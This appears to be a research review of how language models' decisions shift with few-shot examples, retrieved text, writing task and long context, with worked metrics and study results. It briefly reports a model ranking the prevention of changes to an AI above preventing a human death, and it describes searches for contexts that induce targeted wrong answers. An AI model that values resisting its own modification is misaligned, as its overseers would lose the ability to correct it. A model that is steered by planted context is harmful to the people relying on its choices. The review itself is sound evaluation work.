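Label bias is a tendency to favour certain answers regardless of the query. Examples can cause it through the majority and recency biases described in the previous section. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) measured it in two ways on 279 tasks, using ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters.

The first measure, BiasScore, uses the model's probabilities. The researchers average the probability of each label y over queries whose correct answer is known, giving every correct label equal weight. They then compare these averages p̂(y) with an even split over the set of labels Y:

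$$\text{BiasScore}=\frac12\sum_{y\in Y}\left|\hat p(y)-\frac{1}{|Y|}\right|$$

The second is the relative standard deviation of accuracy, or RSD. It compares the accuracy on queries with each correct label, accᵢ, with the overall accuracy:

$$\text{RSD}=\frac{1}{\text{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_i(\text{acc}_i-\text{acc})^2}$$

Suppose the online shop's assistant answers questions about whether a product is under warranty, and the correct answer is "covered" for half of them. If it gives "covered" an average probability of 0.6, its BiasScore is 0.1. If it is right about 90% of the covered products and 50% of the others, its overall accuracy is 70% and its RSD is 0.20/0.70 = 0.29.

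Llama-2-7B was far more biased than that, with a mean RSD of 0.69 when its prompts contained eight examples. The bias also varied greatly across five example sets, with a standard deviation of 0.316. The average RSD was 0.35 with the least biased of the five sets for each task and 1.10 with the most biased. When the researchers picked the sets by BiasScore instead, the average BiasScore ranged from 0.024 to 0.119. Sets with a high RSD also tended to give poor overall performance (a correlation of −0.74), so when an example set performs badly, it is often because it makes the model fail on particular labels.

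Neither measure shows which label the model favours. Suppose a new example set reverses the shop assistant's bias, so that the assistant answers correctly for 50% of the covered products and 90% of the others. Its accuracy is still 70% and its RSD is still 0.29, but at least 40 of its 100 answers have changed.

Reif and Schwartz found that, on tasks with two labels, the split of eight examples between the labels made little difference to average bias or performance unless at least seven had the same label. This doesn't show that few answers flipped, because the averages combine sets of examples dominated by one label with sets dominated by the other. If each kind of set pushed answers towards its own majority, many answers could flip while the averages stayed the same. Retrieved sets may also be one-sided more often than random ones, because similar cases tend to share an answer.

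Dikaios and colleagues report figures that set a minimum on how many answers changed. They compared the share of predictions given to each label with the true shares, using total variation distance, which is the smallest share of predictions that would need a different label for the two to match. Llama 3.2's distance on MNLI was 0.278 with one "entailment" example in the prompt and 0.607 with one "neutral" example. The two sets of predictions must therefore be at least 0.329 apart, so changing the example changed at least 33% of the answers on average. The same calculation gives at least 6% for Gemma 2. Mistral 7B's scores did not depend significantly on the example's label.

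Label bias probably also accounts for some of the early variation. Zhang and colleagues tried calibration, which estimates a model's bias from its answers to empty inputs such as "N/A" and corrects for it. On news topics, this cut the standard deviation across example sets from 17.5 to 4.0 points for Ada and from 14.0 to 6.1 for Babbage, but raised it from 9.3 to 12.0 for GPT-2.

### Do more examples solve the problem?

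Many-shot prompting puts dozens to thousands of examples in one prompt. If the whole pool of examples fits, retrieval is unnecessary, and the example section of the prompt changes only when the pool or the order of the examples changes.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that the choice of examples matters much less in long prompts. They tested models of about 7 billion parameters on classification tasks with 6 to 151 labels. On Banking-77, a task of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, selecting examples with BM25 beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example per prompt and by 4.9 points with 1,500.

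In the longest prompts, a version of Llama-2 with an 80,000-token context window lost at most 5 points of accuracy when it used one random set of examples for every query instead of retrieved examples. Other models lost more. On a task with 50 question types, Mistral lost 9.1 points and Qwen2.5 lost 6.8, each with the largest number of examples tested. On Banking-77, the long-context Llama-2 scored about 88% with random examples and 93% with retrieved ones, so between 5% and 19% of its answers differed.

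Bertsch and colleagues also shuffled the examples and measured the share of predictions that changed. On every dataset, this share was less than half as large with 1,000 examples as with ten. This is good evidence that longer prompts make individual answers less sensitive to order, but it doesn't show what happens when the examples are replaced with different ones.

The order of examples can still matter in a long prompt. With 1,169 examples on a 151-label task, grouping examples with the same label lowered one model's accuracy by 25.7 points, so at least 25.7% of its answers changed. The researchers suspect that a model with a long prompt mainly uses attention to find the few examples relevant to the query. Models did nearly as well when each example could attend only to nearby ones, as long as the query could attend to them all. If so, removing one close match from a thousand examples could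 still change an answer.

Selection also matters less for Google's larger models as the number of examples grows. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 examples on four datasets. With more examples, random selection came close to similarity-based selection on three of the datasets. On the fourth, which involves sorting questions into 50 types, random selection was still catching up at 200 examples. The most similar examples help most, and each further one is less similar to the query, so adding more eventually brings little benefit.

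These scores measure performance, not how often answers flip. The study also shows that a few similar examples can still matter in a long prompt. Combining the 20 most similar examples with a larger fixed set matched or beat selecting every example by similarity. Most of such a prompt stays the same from query to query, but the examples that change are the ones most likely to influence the answer.

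Adding more retrieved examples can make answers worse. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on Banking-77 with up to 5,390 examples. When they retrieved the most similar examples from each of the 77 categories, accuracy was 83.4% with one example per category and 67.4% with 70, so at least 16% of the answers must have changed. Accuracy was 82.3% with 5,390 examples chosen at random, with no quota for each category.

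Bertsch and colleagues saw no such decline with BM25 on the same task. The two studies used different models and retrievers, and the order of the examples may also have contributed to the different results. Retrieving category by category could group examples with the same label, an arrangement that greatly hurt performance in the earlier study.

With random examples, accuracy in the newer study levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per category but still varied by 2–3% across ten random orders. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the larger Llama-3.3-70B peaked at 51.9% with four examples and fell to 48.8% with 32. Upasani and colleagues call their findings preliminary because most come from a single dataset.

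### Evidence on current models

None of these studies tested a current flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Bertsch and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B with 50 to 3,000 examples, and accuracy on a simple classification task soon levelled off. They ran each setup only once, so their results can't be used to measure how much the choice of examples mattered. The Gemini models in Golchin and colleagues' study are also several generations old. The most recent models tested are Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5. When Qiu and colleagues edited the examples, the average accuracy of the largest versions of these models changed little.

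Current flagship models are probably at least as stable on easy tasks. If a model is 98% accurate with each of two example sets, its answers can differ on at most 4% of the queries. Answers can change more often on harder questions, where accuracy is lower, and a system may do better to abstain on questions where its answers vary. Accuracy sets no such limit on choices between a refund and a credit, because those have no correct answer.

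## Do models adopt a preference shown only through examples?

Even when a choice has no correct answer, a tester can check whether it fits the preference shown in the examples. One way is to use examples that contradict a model's usual choice and count how often the choice changes. Another is to put one person's past decisions in the prompt and compare the model's next choices with that person's.

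### Stated rules against examples

In *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) tried to reverse the usual choices of 20 language models, all now old. They had GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet write 1,730 dilemmas in which both options are defensible. Each dilemma sets truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, or justice against mercy. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife, and must either urge him to confess or keep his secret.

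The models had clear preferences by default. On dilemmas that a model answered the same way across four versions of the question, the models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time, the long term over the short term 84% of the time, and the community over the individual 72% of the time. For the fourth pair, justice and mercy, the paper reports a 68% majority for mercy in one place and for justice in another.

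Yuan and colleagues then asked each model to favour the value it had not chosen. In one condition, the prompt stated that this value was more important than the other. In the second, the prompt contained one, five or ten dilemmas from different areas of life, each with an action that served this value, and an instruction to follow the preference shown in these examples. The table gives the share of cases in which the model changed its original choice.

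| Model | Stated rule | One example | Best result with five or ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1% | 13.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.8% | 11.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 19.5% | 40.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rate with examples, 44.1%. Going from five examples to ten made little difference for GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, while Qwen2-72B's rate fell from 28.3% to 18.7%. With a stated rule, a small Mistral model had the highest rate, 85.4%, but this figure is hard to interpret because about a quarter of the model's answers to the original question were invalid.

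The researchers attribute the gap to the extra inference that examples require. A model has to work out which value the examples favour, then which action in the new dilemma serves it. Under the belief-update model described earlier, ten examples may also be too few to outweigh a strong default.

The dilemmas may also be part of the problem. Stating the preference as a rule worked almost every time in dilemmas of truth against loyalty, but only about 60% of the time in dilemmas of the individual against the community. In one of the latter, a conservationist can report illegal logging or keep quiet to protect local jobs. The dataset counts reporting as the choice for the individual, although reporting mainly protects a habitat. A model could interpret the rule correctly and still fail this item, and examples labelled this way would not show the preference clearly.

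### Separating position from value

The experiment also confounds value with position. In every dilemma, Action A served the first value of the pair and Action B the second. One version of the examples always showed Action A and the other always showed Action B, so a model that had learned to prefer loyalty would have given the same answers as one that had learned to answer "B".

The paper's prompt template limits this problem by showing only the action taken in each example, without its letter or the rejected alternative. A model that received exactly this text could not have copied a letter from the examples. But the answer that counted as following the examples still had a fixed position. If a longer prompt made a model favour Action A, flips towards the first value would become more common and flips towards the second less common. These effects might not cancel out, because the design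 did not make the two kinds of flip equally common.

A better test would show both options in every example and vary their letters independently of their values. For examples in which truth is always preferred, the next table compares a model that follows that value with one that copies the letter of the preferred option.

| Letter of truth in the examples | Letter of truth in the query | Follows the value | Copies the letter |
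|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | truth | truth |
| A | B | truth | loyalty |
| B | A | truth | loyalty |
| B | B | truth | truth |

The tester would repeat all four rows with examples in which loyalty always wins. Let P(T, i, j) be the share of queries on which the model chooses truth when the examples favour truth, the winning option has letter i in the examples, and truth has letter j in the query. P(L, i, j) is the same share when the examples favour loyalty. The effect of the value alone is then

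$$V=\frac14\sum_{i,j}\big[P(T,i,j)-P(L,i,j)\big]$$

A model that always follows the value scores 1, and one that only copies letters scores 0. In the original design, which tied letters to values, both models would score 1 if the examples showed the letters.

The test would be more informative if it included example sets split evenly between truth and loyalty, which would show the effect of adding examples that express no consistent preference. Using several different sets that favour the same value would also show how much the choice depends on the particular examples. Yuan and colleagues do not report repeating the test with different examples of the same preference, so their figures show how often examples changed a choice, but not whether other examples of that preference would have changed the same choices.

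### Twenty decisions about kidneys

A person's real decisions are messier than examples built to favour one value. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used an existing survey in which 132 people each decided 40 imaginary cases. In each case, one kidney was available for two patients who differed in attributes such as age and drinking habits. The prompt contained 20 of a person's decisions, and the model had to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. The study did not use a retriever to select the examples.

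For comparison, the researchers fitted two simple statistical learners, a decision tree and a very small neural network, to the same 20 decisions, separately for each person. The decision tree predicts each choice using up to four yes-or-no questions about the patients. The table shows accuracy when the only options were the two patients.

| Predictor | No examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
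| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

With examples, four models improved and four got worse. Their average accuracy was 58.6% without examples and 58.4% with them, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results were similar when indecision was allowed as a third answer. The language models' average rose from 46.5% to 47.8%, while the neural network reached 76.1%.

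The simple learners' success shows that 20 decisions contain enough information about a person, so a lack of information doesn't explain the language models' poor results. The learners had an easier task, though, because they only had to weigh a few attributes, whereas a language model has to process descriptions of patients and has existing preferences about who should get a kidney.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, but anywhere from 3% to 82% of its predictions could have changed, according to the earlier formula for two-option questions.

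### Simulating one evaluator

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tried to predict how particular people would rate pairs of chatbot replies. They recruited 32 trained annotators. On each of two tasks, 21 of them judged 100 pairs, choosing the more helpful or more harmless reply, or stating no preference.

PersonaJudge makes each prediction in two rounds. In the first, the model uses examples of the evaluator's past judgments to predict whether the evaluator would have any preference. If it predicts a preference, it then predicts which reply the evaluator would prefer, using a second prompt whose examples include only pairs on which that evaluator had a preference.

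The researchers divided each evaluator's 100 judgments into a pool of 40 for examples and 60 for testing. For each round, they drew one, two, four or eight examples at random, balancing the answers where possible. Half the examples for the first round showed no preference, and half of those for the second favoured reply A. Some examples also included the evaluator's spoken explanation, a log of their mouse and keyboard activity, or both. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier.

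Without examples, the models' average accuracy was 45.2% on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Averaged over all setups, examples raised this to 48.0% and 51.0%. The setup the researchers recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken explanations, reached 58.1% and 55.8%. Including activity logs often lowered accuracy.

To check that the gains came from the right person's examples, He and colleagues also scored each prediction made for one evaluator against another evaluator's judgments. This shows how well another person's examples would have done.

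| Number of examples | Harmlessness: own | Harmlessness: other people's | Helpfulness: own | Helpfulness: other people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

With four or eight examples, the models scored about four to five points higher when shown a person's own judgments than when shown somebody else's. They had therefore learned something about the individual, but not much. PersonaJudge did about as well as always predicting an evaluator's most common answer. The balanced sampling may partly explain this, because it hides how often each person has no preference. Someone who is rarely neutral and someone who usually is would both appear neutral in half of the first-round examples.

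The hardest cases are those where an evaluator disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the same pair. PersonaJudge predicted the evaluator's answer in 36.7% of these cases on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. He et al. note that always giving the majority's answer would score zero here. But random guessing among the three answers would score 33.3%.

The study used a single random draw of examples for each combination of evaluator and setup, so it does not measure how much results vary across example sets. The researchers acknowledge that some variation may remain unmeasured, and individual results suggest that it could be large. On harmlessness, average accuracy for one evaluator was 30.0% with one example, 44.2% with two, 77.5% with four and 60.7% with eight. On average, at least a third of the predictions for this person must have changed between two examples and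 four. Both the number of examples and the examples themselves changed, so the jump cannot be attributed to either.

That evaluator was probably neutral about most pairs. Without examples, the models almost never predicted neutrality, and they matched the evaluator's answers at most 18.3% of the time. If the evaluator was mostly neutral, accuracy depended mainly on how often a set of examples led the models to predict neutrality in the first round.

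### How weak uptake and instability go together

If examples have little effect on a model's preference, it might seem that changing them should have little effect on its choices. But examples can move many choices without conveying the rule behind them. Suppose Dana gives credit for broken goods that cost less than $50 and a refund for anything dearer. A customer complains about a $40 blender, and the retriever returns one of two sets of her past decisions:

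| Set S | Set S′ |
|---|---|
| $30 kettle, credit | $35 toaster, credit |
| $45 blender, credit | $90 blender, refund |
| $120 mixer, refund | $150 blender, refund |

Both sets fit Dana's rule. A model that worked out the rule would choose credit with either set. A model that followed the most common decision would choose credit with S and a refund with S′, so its choice would flip whenever the retrieved set changed and would match Dana's only half the time.

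More generally, let u be the share of example sets, all showing the same preference, that lead a model to the choice they support on a particular query. Two sets picked at random then lead to different choices with probability 2u(1 − u). If ū is the average of u over all queries, or the average uptake, the expected rate of disagreement is

$$d = 2\bar u(1-\bar u)-2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The variance term matters because uptake can be uneven. If some queries always follow the examples and the rest never do, d is zero whatever the average. If every query is equally open to influence, the variance is zero and disagreement is as high as the average allows. For the rates observed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the limits would be:

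| Average uptake | Where the figure comes from | Highest expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | one example | 23.5% |
| 44.1% | best result with more examples | 49.3% |
| 83.1% | stated rule, for comparison | 28.1% |

The possible disagreement between repeated draws is near its highest when examples succeed a little under half the time. Adding examples more than tripled how often Claude adopted the preference, but it also roughly doubled how much its choices could vary between draws. Repeated draws would be needed to tell whether they did vary that much.

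PersonaJudge provides more direct evidence that examples can change a model's choices without improving them. On harmlessness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet predicted neutrality for 2.3% of pairs without examples and 12.6% with them, so on average at least 10.3% of its predictions must have changed. Yet its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.4%. The evaluators had no preference in 43.9% of their judgments, so the examples brought the model's rate of neutral predictions closer to theirs, but the model often predicted neutrality for the wrong pairs or made new errors on other pairs.

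Gemini 2.0 Flash shows a similar contrast across two tests in the kidney study. Showing it 20 of a person's decisions raised its prediction accuracy by only 1.2 points. In the other test, each model answered 14 kidney questions in one conversation, with the earlier questions and its own answers still in the prompt. Changing the order of the questions changed which patient Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred in 43% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences never changed with the order, and it gained the most from a person's examples. GPT-4o did not fit this pattern, since reordering changed its preferences in only 7% of cases but its predictions got worse with examples.

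### Tests on newer models

In a test of humour, a newer model picked up preferences much more strongly. Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, had Claude Opus 4.5 predict which of two cards GPT-4o would pick as funnier in a party game where players complete a sentence. They kept only the pairs on which the two models consistently disagreed, so Claude had to go against its own preference to predict correctly.

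| What Claude received | Matches GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|
| No information about the judge | 0.7% |
| An instruction to predict a judge's choice | 19.0% |
| The same, naming GPT-4o as the judge | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o's past choices | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o's past choices and its reasons | 82.3% |

The researchers randomised the order of the cards in the test, unlike in *Right vs. Right*, where the positions were fixed. The instructions only told Claude whose choice to predict and did not describe GPT-4o's taste, so the result does not contradict the earlier finding that stated rules work better than examples.

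Uptake may also have been easier here than in the moral dilemmas. The game used 32 answer cards and 11 sentences, so the same cards appeared in the examples and the test. Claude could have done well by noticing which cards GPT-4o tended to pick, without learning anything about its sense of humour. A test with new cards would separate the two explanations. By the formula above, even at 72.8% uptake, different sets of past choices could lead to different predictions on up to 40% of pairs.

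Past conversations are harder to learn from than a list of choices. *CUPID* (2025) tested whether models could infer what a user wanted from earlier sessions in which the user's preferences depended on context. Most models scored below 50% on F1, which penalises both missed and invented details, and none scored above 60%. Scores rose by about 20 to 30 points when the prompt contained only the sessions relevant to the current request. A good retriever might therefore help a great deal, but the test used an ideal selection of sessions, not a real retriever's output. The models also tended to rely on the most recent sessions, which helped when a user's preference had changed.

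More recent models can have the opposite problem and apply a preference where it does not fit. *PairPref* (2026) tests models on pairs of situations, only one of which calls for following a user's remembered preference. When models chose between prepared replies, they handled both situations correctly in at most 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, this fell to between 3.6% and 18.3%, mostly because they followed the preference both times. For example, one user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the affordable coffee from the prepared replies, but in its own answer told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. These preferences came from memory, so the results show how models use a known preference rather than how well they infer one from examples.

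No published study appears to have run a real retriever over a changing pool of examples and measured how often choices of value or taste flip. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes close. One of the methods it compares, PersonalLLM, retrieves a user's similar past interactions as examples. The data include Prism, a collection of feedback on values and controversial topics from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The comparison measures how well each method predicts which of two replies a user prefers, so it does not show whether retrieving different interactions would have changed the prediction.

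Zhang, Yuan and their co-authors also argue that many personalised systems confuse a person's lasting traits with the circumstances of one episode. Retrieval by similarity could add to this confusion because it favours cases that share the query's circumstances. If all of Dana's retrieved decisions concern cracked blenders, a model has little chance to infer that price is what matters to her.

Data like that of He and colleagues would be enough for a first test. A tester could hide a random tenth of an evaluator's 40 past judgments, retrieve the eight remaining judgments most similar to each new pair, and repeat this ten times. With 21 evaluators and 60 test pairs each, that would take 12,600 predictions per model and task, plus repeat runs of identical prompts.

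## Does retrieved text sway choices it gives no reason to change?

When retrieved examples change a model's choice, the model may be copying the decisions in them. Other retrieved text, such as a news report or a product review, usually contains no decision to copy. It also allows a cleaner test, because researchers can add a passage that doesn't change the right answer and check whether the model's choice changes.

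Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, call this passive exposure. They gave models the same tasks with and without an added passage, which came in a separate message just before the task. The prompt did not instruct the model to agree with the passage. They placed every passage by hand, and none was a solved example, so their results show how sensitive models are to added text, not how an example retriever behaves.

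### Reports of failure and success

The first experiment used 24 choices between a more cautious and a less cautious action. In one, an arts centre has a new way of folding eighty sets of greeting cards, and can try it on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. Each task had two invented reports about other organisations, one describing failures and the other reliable performance. Eight models answered every task 120 times per condition, across six prompt formats and both option orders. (Claude answered only 23 tasks, because a safety filter interfered with one.)

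The table gives the share of less cautious choices without a report, then the change in percentage points after each kind of report.

| Model | No report | After failures | After successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.9% | −0.1 | +19.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.7% | −5.0 | +24.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.6% | −14.9 | +24.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.2% | −31.4 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9% | −19.1 | +26.3 |
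| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | −49.9 | +17.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7% | −36.0 | +36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8% | −40.1 | +42.0 |

Claude chose the less cautious action 0.7% of the time after reading about failures and 82.7% of the time after reading about successes, so swapping one report for the other changed at least 82% of its choices.

The failure report in the greeting-card task arguably gives a reason to change the decision, although Zheng and colleagues describe the reports as giving none. It covers new procedures that worked at first and then went wrong when repeated, and it says organisations lost less when they tried unfamiliar procedures on a small scale. The records come from workshops and repair depots and, according to the report, overrepresent losses, but they are still relevant to whether to try ten sets first and might sway a careful person.

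The size of the shift does not settle the matter either. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been tossing a coin on every task, even a weak reason could properly have tipped it towards caution. The confidence interval suggests that it was not. Sol almost never chose the less cautious action after a failure report, so its drop on each task nearly equals its starting rate on that task. The 95% interval for the average drop runs from 34.1 to 65.3 points, which implies that the starting rates had a standard deviation of about

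$$\frac{65.3-34.1}{3.92}\times\sqrt{24}\approx 39 \text{ points}$$

The largest possible value is about 50, reached when every rate is 0% or 100%. So Sol must have made the same choice nearly every time on many tasks, and the failure reports changed a good number of those choices. But a model can make the same choice every time even in a close case, so the design can't settle how to interpret these changes.

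Success reports swayed Qwen3-32B more when it wrote out its reasoning first, raising its less cautious choices by 54.8 points, compared with 31.3 without reasoning. The effect of failure reports also grew, from 24.4 to 30.2 points, but that difference could be chance. In all 48 reasoning traces that the researchers read, the model used the report to support an action. In 25 of them, it first noted a limit of the evidence, such as that it showed only a correlation. In one trace, the model claimed that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the organisations in the report, which neither text had stated. Qwen3-32B was the only model that the researchers tested with reasoning. They ran the three commercial models with it switched off, so the table doesn't show how those models would behave with it on.

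Many systems deliver retrieved text as tool output. In a smaller comparison, this weakened the effect in some models but did not reliably remove it. Llama's shift towards caution after failure reports fell from 37.0 points to 8.0, while Gemma's rose from 18.5 to 22.0. Mistral became less cautious after failure reports. The position of the passage changed along with its label, so either could explain the differences.

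### Opinions from strangers

Zheng and colleagues also used real Reddit comments in 15 invented situations about buying or renting a home, wind or nuclear power, and remote or office work. Each option had one comment in its favour. For comparison, the models also read neutral passages, some on the same topic and some on unrelated subjects such as baking. They tested the five open models and measured the probability each model gave to each option instead of counting choices.

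Swapping a comment for its opposite changed the probability of an option by 55.5 points on housing, 39.9 on energy and 27.8 on work. The next table shows how much each comment raised the probability of the option it favoured, compared with a neutral passage.

| Comment favours | Compared with a neutral passage on the topic | Compared with an unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | +23.2 | +21.7 |
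| Renting | +32.4 | +33.9 |
| Wind | +12.8 | +15.9 |
| Nuclear | +27.2 | +24.1 |
| Remote work | +12.2 | +18.3 |
| Office work | +15.7 | +9.5 |

The controls matter most for the work question, where neutral passages about workplaces raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points on their own, although that increase could be due to chance. Compared with those passages, neither comment about work had an effect distinguishable from zero. On housing and energy, the comments clearly did more than raise the topic.

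It is also impossible to decide whether these shifts are justified. The comment in favour of renting mentions the cost of repairs, which is a legitimate consideration for a house buyer, and Zheng and colleagues accept that other people's experiences can be good reasons in an open-ended recommendation. But the models presumably had this information already, and the comment shown was one of two that the researchers had available. If a retriever returned only one of them, a large shift would be due as much to the missing comment as to the one retrieved.

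### Choices with a correct answer

When the user has said what should decide a choice, retrieved text about other things gives no reason to change it. In 24 product tasks, the five open models had to pick the cheapest product that met every listed requirement. One task asked for a charger of at least 65 watts. The first charger met that requirement and cost A$49, while the second cost A$44 but supplied only 60 watts. The added reviews covered things like packaging and the tone of customer service.

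Without reviews, the models gave the wrong product an average probability of 9.1%. Reviews changed that as follows, in percentage points:

| Reviewed product | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| The wrong one | +19.2 | +17.1 |

Reviews that criticised the wrong product made the models more likely to choose it. Which product the reviews discussed mattered far more than what they said about it. The models had no reason to change their choices, because the prompt called the listed specifications authoritative and the reviews did not alter them. When the reviews praised the wrong product, the effect ranged from under 4 points for Llama to almost 30 for Mistral.

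Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found a similar effect when six open models chose between candidate answers to a question. The models often rejected a rival because its profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death. Adding the missing fact moved the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length, as it should. But the irrelevant sentence also moved the choice more when it was added to that rival's profile than to a third candidate's.

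That last result reversed when Rastogi used the models' probabilities for a forced one-token answer instead of their written choices. The product results are based on the probabilities of fixed answer labels, so a test with written choices might give somewhat different figures.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added short stories about pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a foul smell, to moral scenarios. Some scenarios had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In these cases, unpleasant stories lowered the small Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action by over 30% on average. Much of this drop came from adding any story at all, since even pleasant ones lowered the probability. Across the four models, the largest drop relative to a neutral story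 was a little over 10%.

Shaw and colleagues concede that moral irrelevance is partly a matter of judgment, and they removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from their usual duties. A bad smell is no reason to abandon an injured person, so the changes in the obvious cases are unwarranted. Reasoning reduced the effect here but did not remove it, whereas it increased the effect of the success reports on Qwen3-32B. This may be because the obvious cases have a clear answer for the reasoning to reach, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm that.

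It is harder to tell whether the models had reason to change their answers on the nine false claims about wind power in Zheng and colleagues' last experiment. Passages about other subjects raised the average probability of accepting a false claim from 13.7% to 28.2%, while acceptance of matched true claims stayed near 89%. Although the researchers say that the passages offered no factual support, one describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needs frequent and complete changes of lubricating fluid, and it is paired with the false claim that wind-turbine gearboxes need new oil every 500 hours. The analogy is weak evidence for that claim, so the models could have had some reason to move towards accepting it even though it is false.

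### How often ordinary context can flip a choice

All these averages come from passages chosen in advance. *JevOut* (2026), a study of models that pick from a fixed list of options, instead searched for contexts that would cause errors. It tried up to 64 ordinary-looking contexts on each decision that a system had first got right. At least one produced a targeted wrong answer for 61.4% to 73.2% of these decisions, depending on the system. Many of the successful contexts added a single sentence.

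These flips are unwarranted, since the appropriate answer stayed the same, but the percentages describe a worst case. Suppose each context had the same independent chance p of flipping a decision. The chance of at least one flip in 64 attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^{64}$$

A p between 1.5% and 2.0% would be enough to produce the reported range. The search also used the results of earlier attempts, so the rate for contexts picked at random could be even lower. Still, a shop that answers thousands of complaints a day would come across some of these contexts without looking for them.

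*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) tested similar models on images and text and found that added cues moved answer probabilities by an average of 2.9 to 9.0 points even when the decision did not flip. Judgments included in the prompt raised the probability of the answer they named, whether it was right or wrong. Someone else's judgment can be evidence, so the results don't show how much of this shift was justified.

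### The kind of text the user asks for

A change in the surrounding task may also change a model's choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task stated. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits, four of them subjective, such as how cool their people are.

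For each trait and each pair of writing tasks, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed. They ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.3-70B after paraphrasing the prompt and after changing the temperature.

| What changed | Tests showing a difference |
|---|---|
| Writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

A test at the usual 5% threshold gives a false alarm about one time in twenty. Temperature therefore had no visible effect, and three positive results out of 30 could easily be chance. The writing task clearly had an effect, although these counts show how often the researchers detected a difference, not how large it was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model, with 33 positive tests out of 60.

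In a second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, including saving lives, receiving money and preventing an AI's shutdown. They ranked the outcomes in nearly the same order across writing tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three conditions.

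Some of this may be appropriate. The models were instructed to reason within the writing task and, for the video script, to speak in the user's voice, so a different idea of which people are cool might suit the audience. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a change in preference from a change in the model's estimate of what the user expects. The results on subjective traits and trade-offs therefore don't establish whether the models' preferences changed.

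A country's life expectancy, however, is the same in a school essay and a video script, so the changes in Claude's choices on it, which appeared in six of the ten pairs of conditions, are unwarranted. Likewise, the online shop's assistant may reasonably use a friendlier tone in a public post than in an email, but it should offer the customer with the cracked jug the same remedy in both.

### Long reading and long conversations

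Text can also build up over a session. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked the same questions again. The debates and persuasion attempts lasted up to ten rounds and concerned moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. The reading was political texts of up to 80,000 words. The table gives the share of stated positions that changed.

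| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
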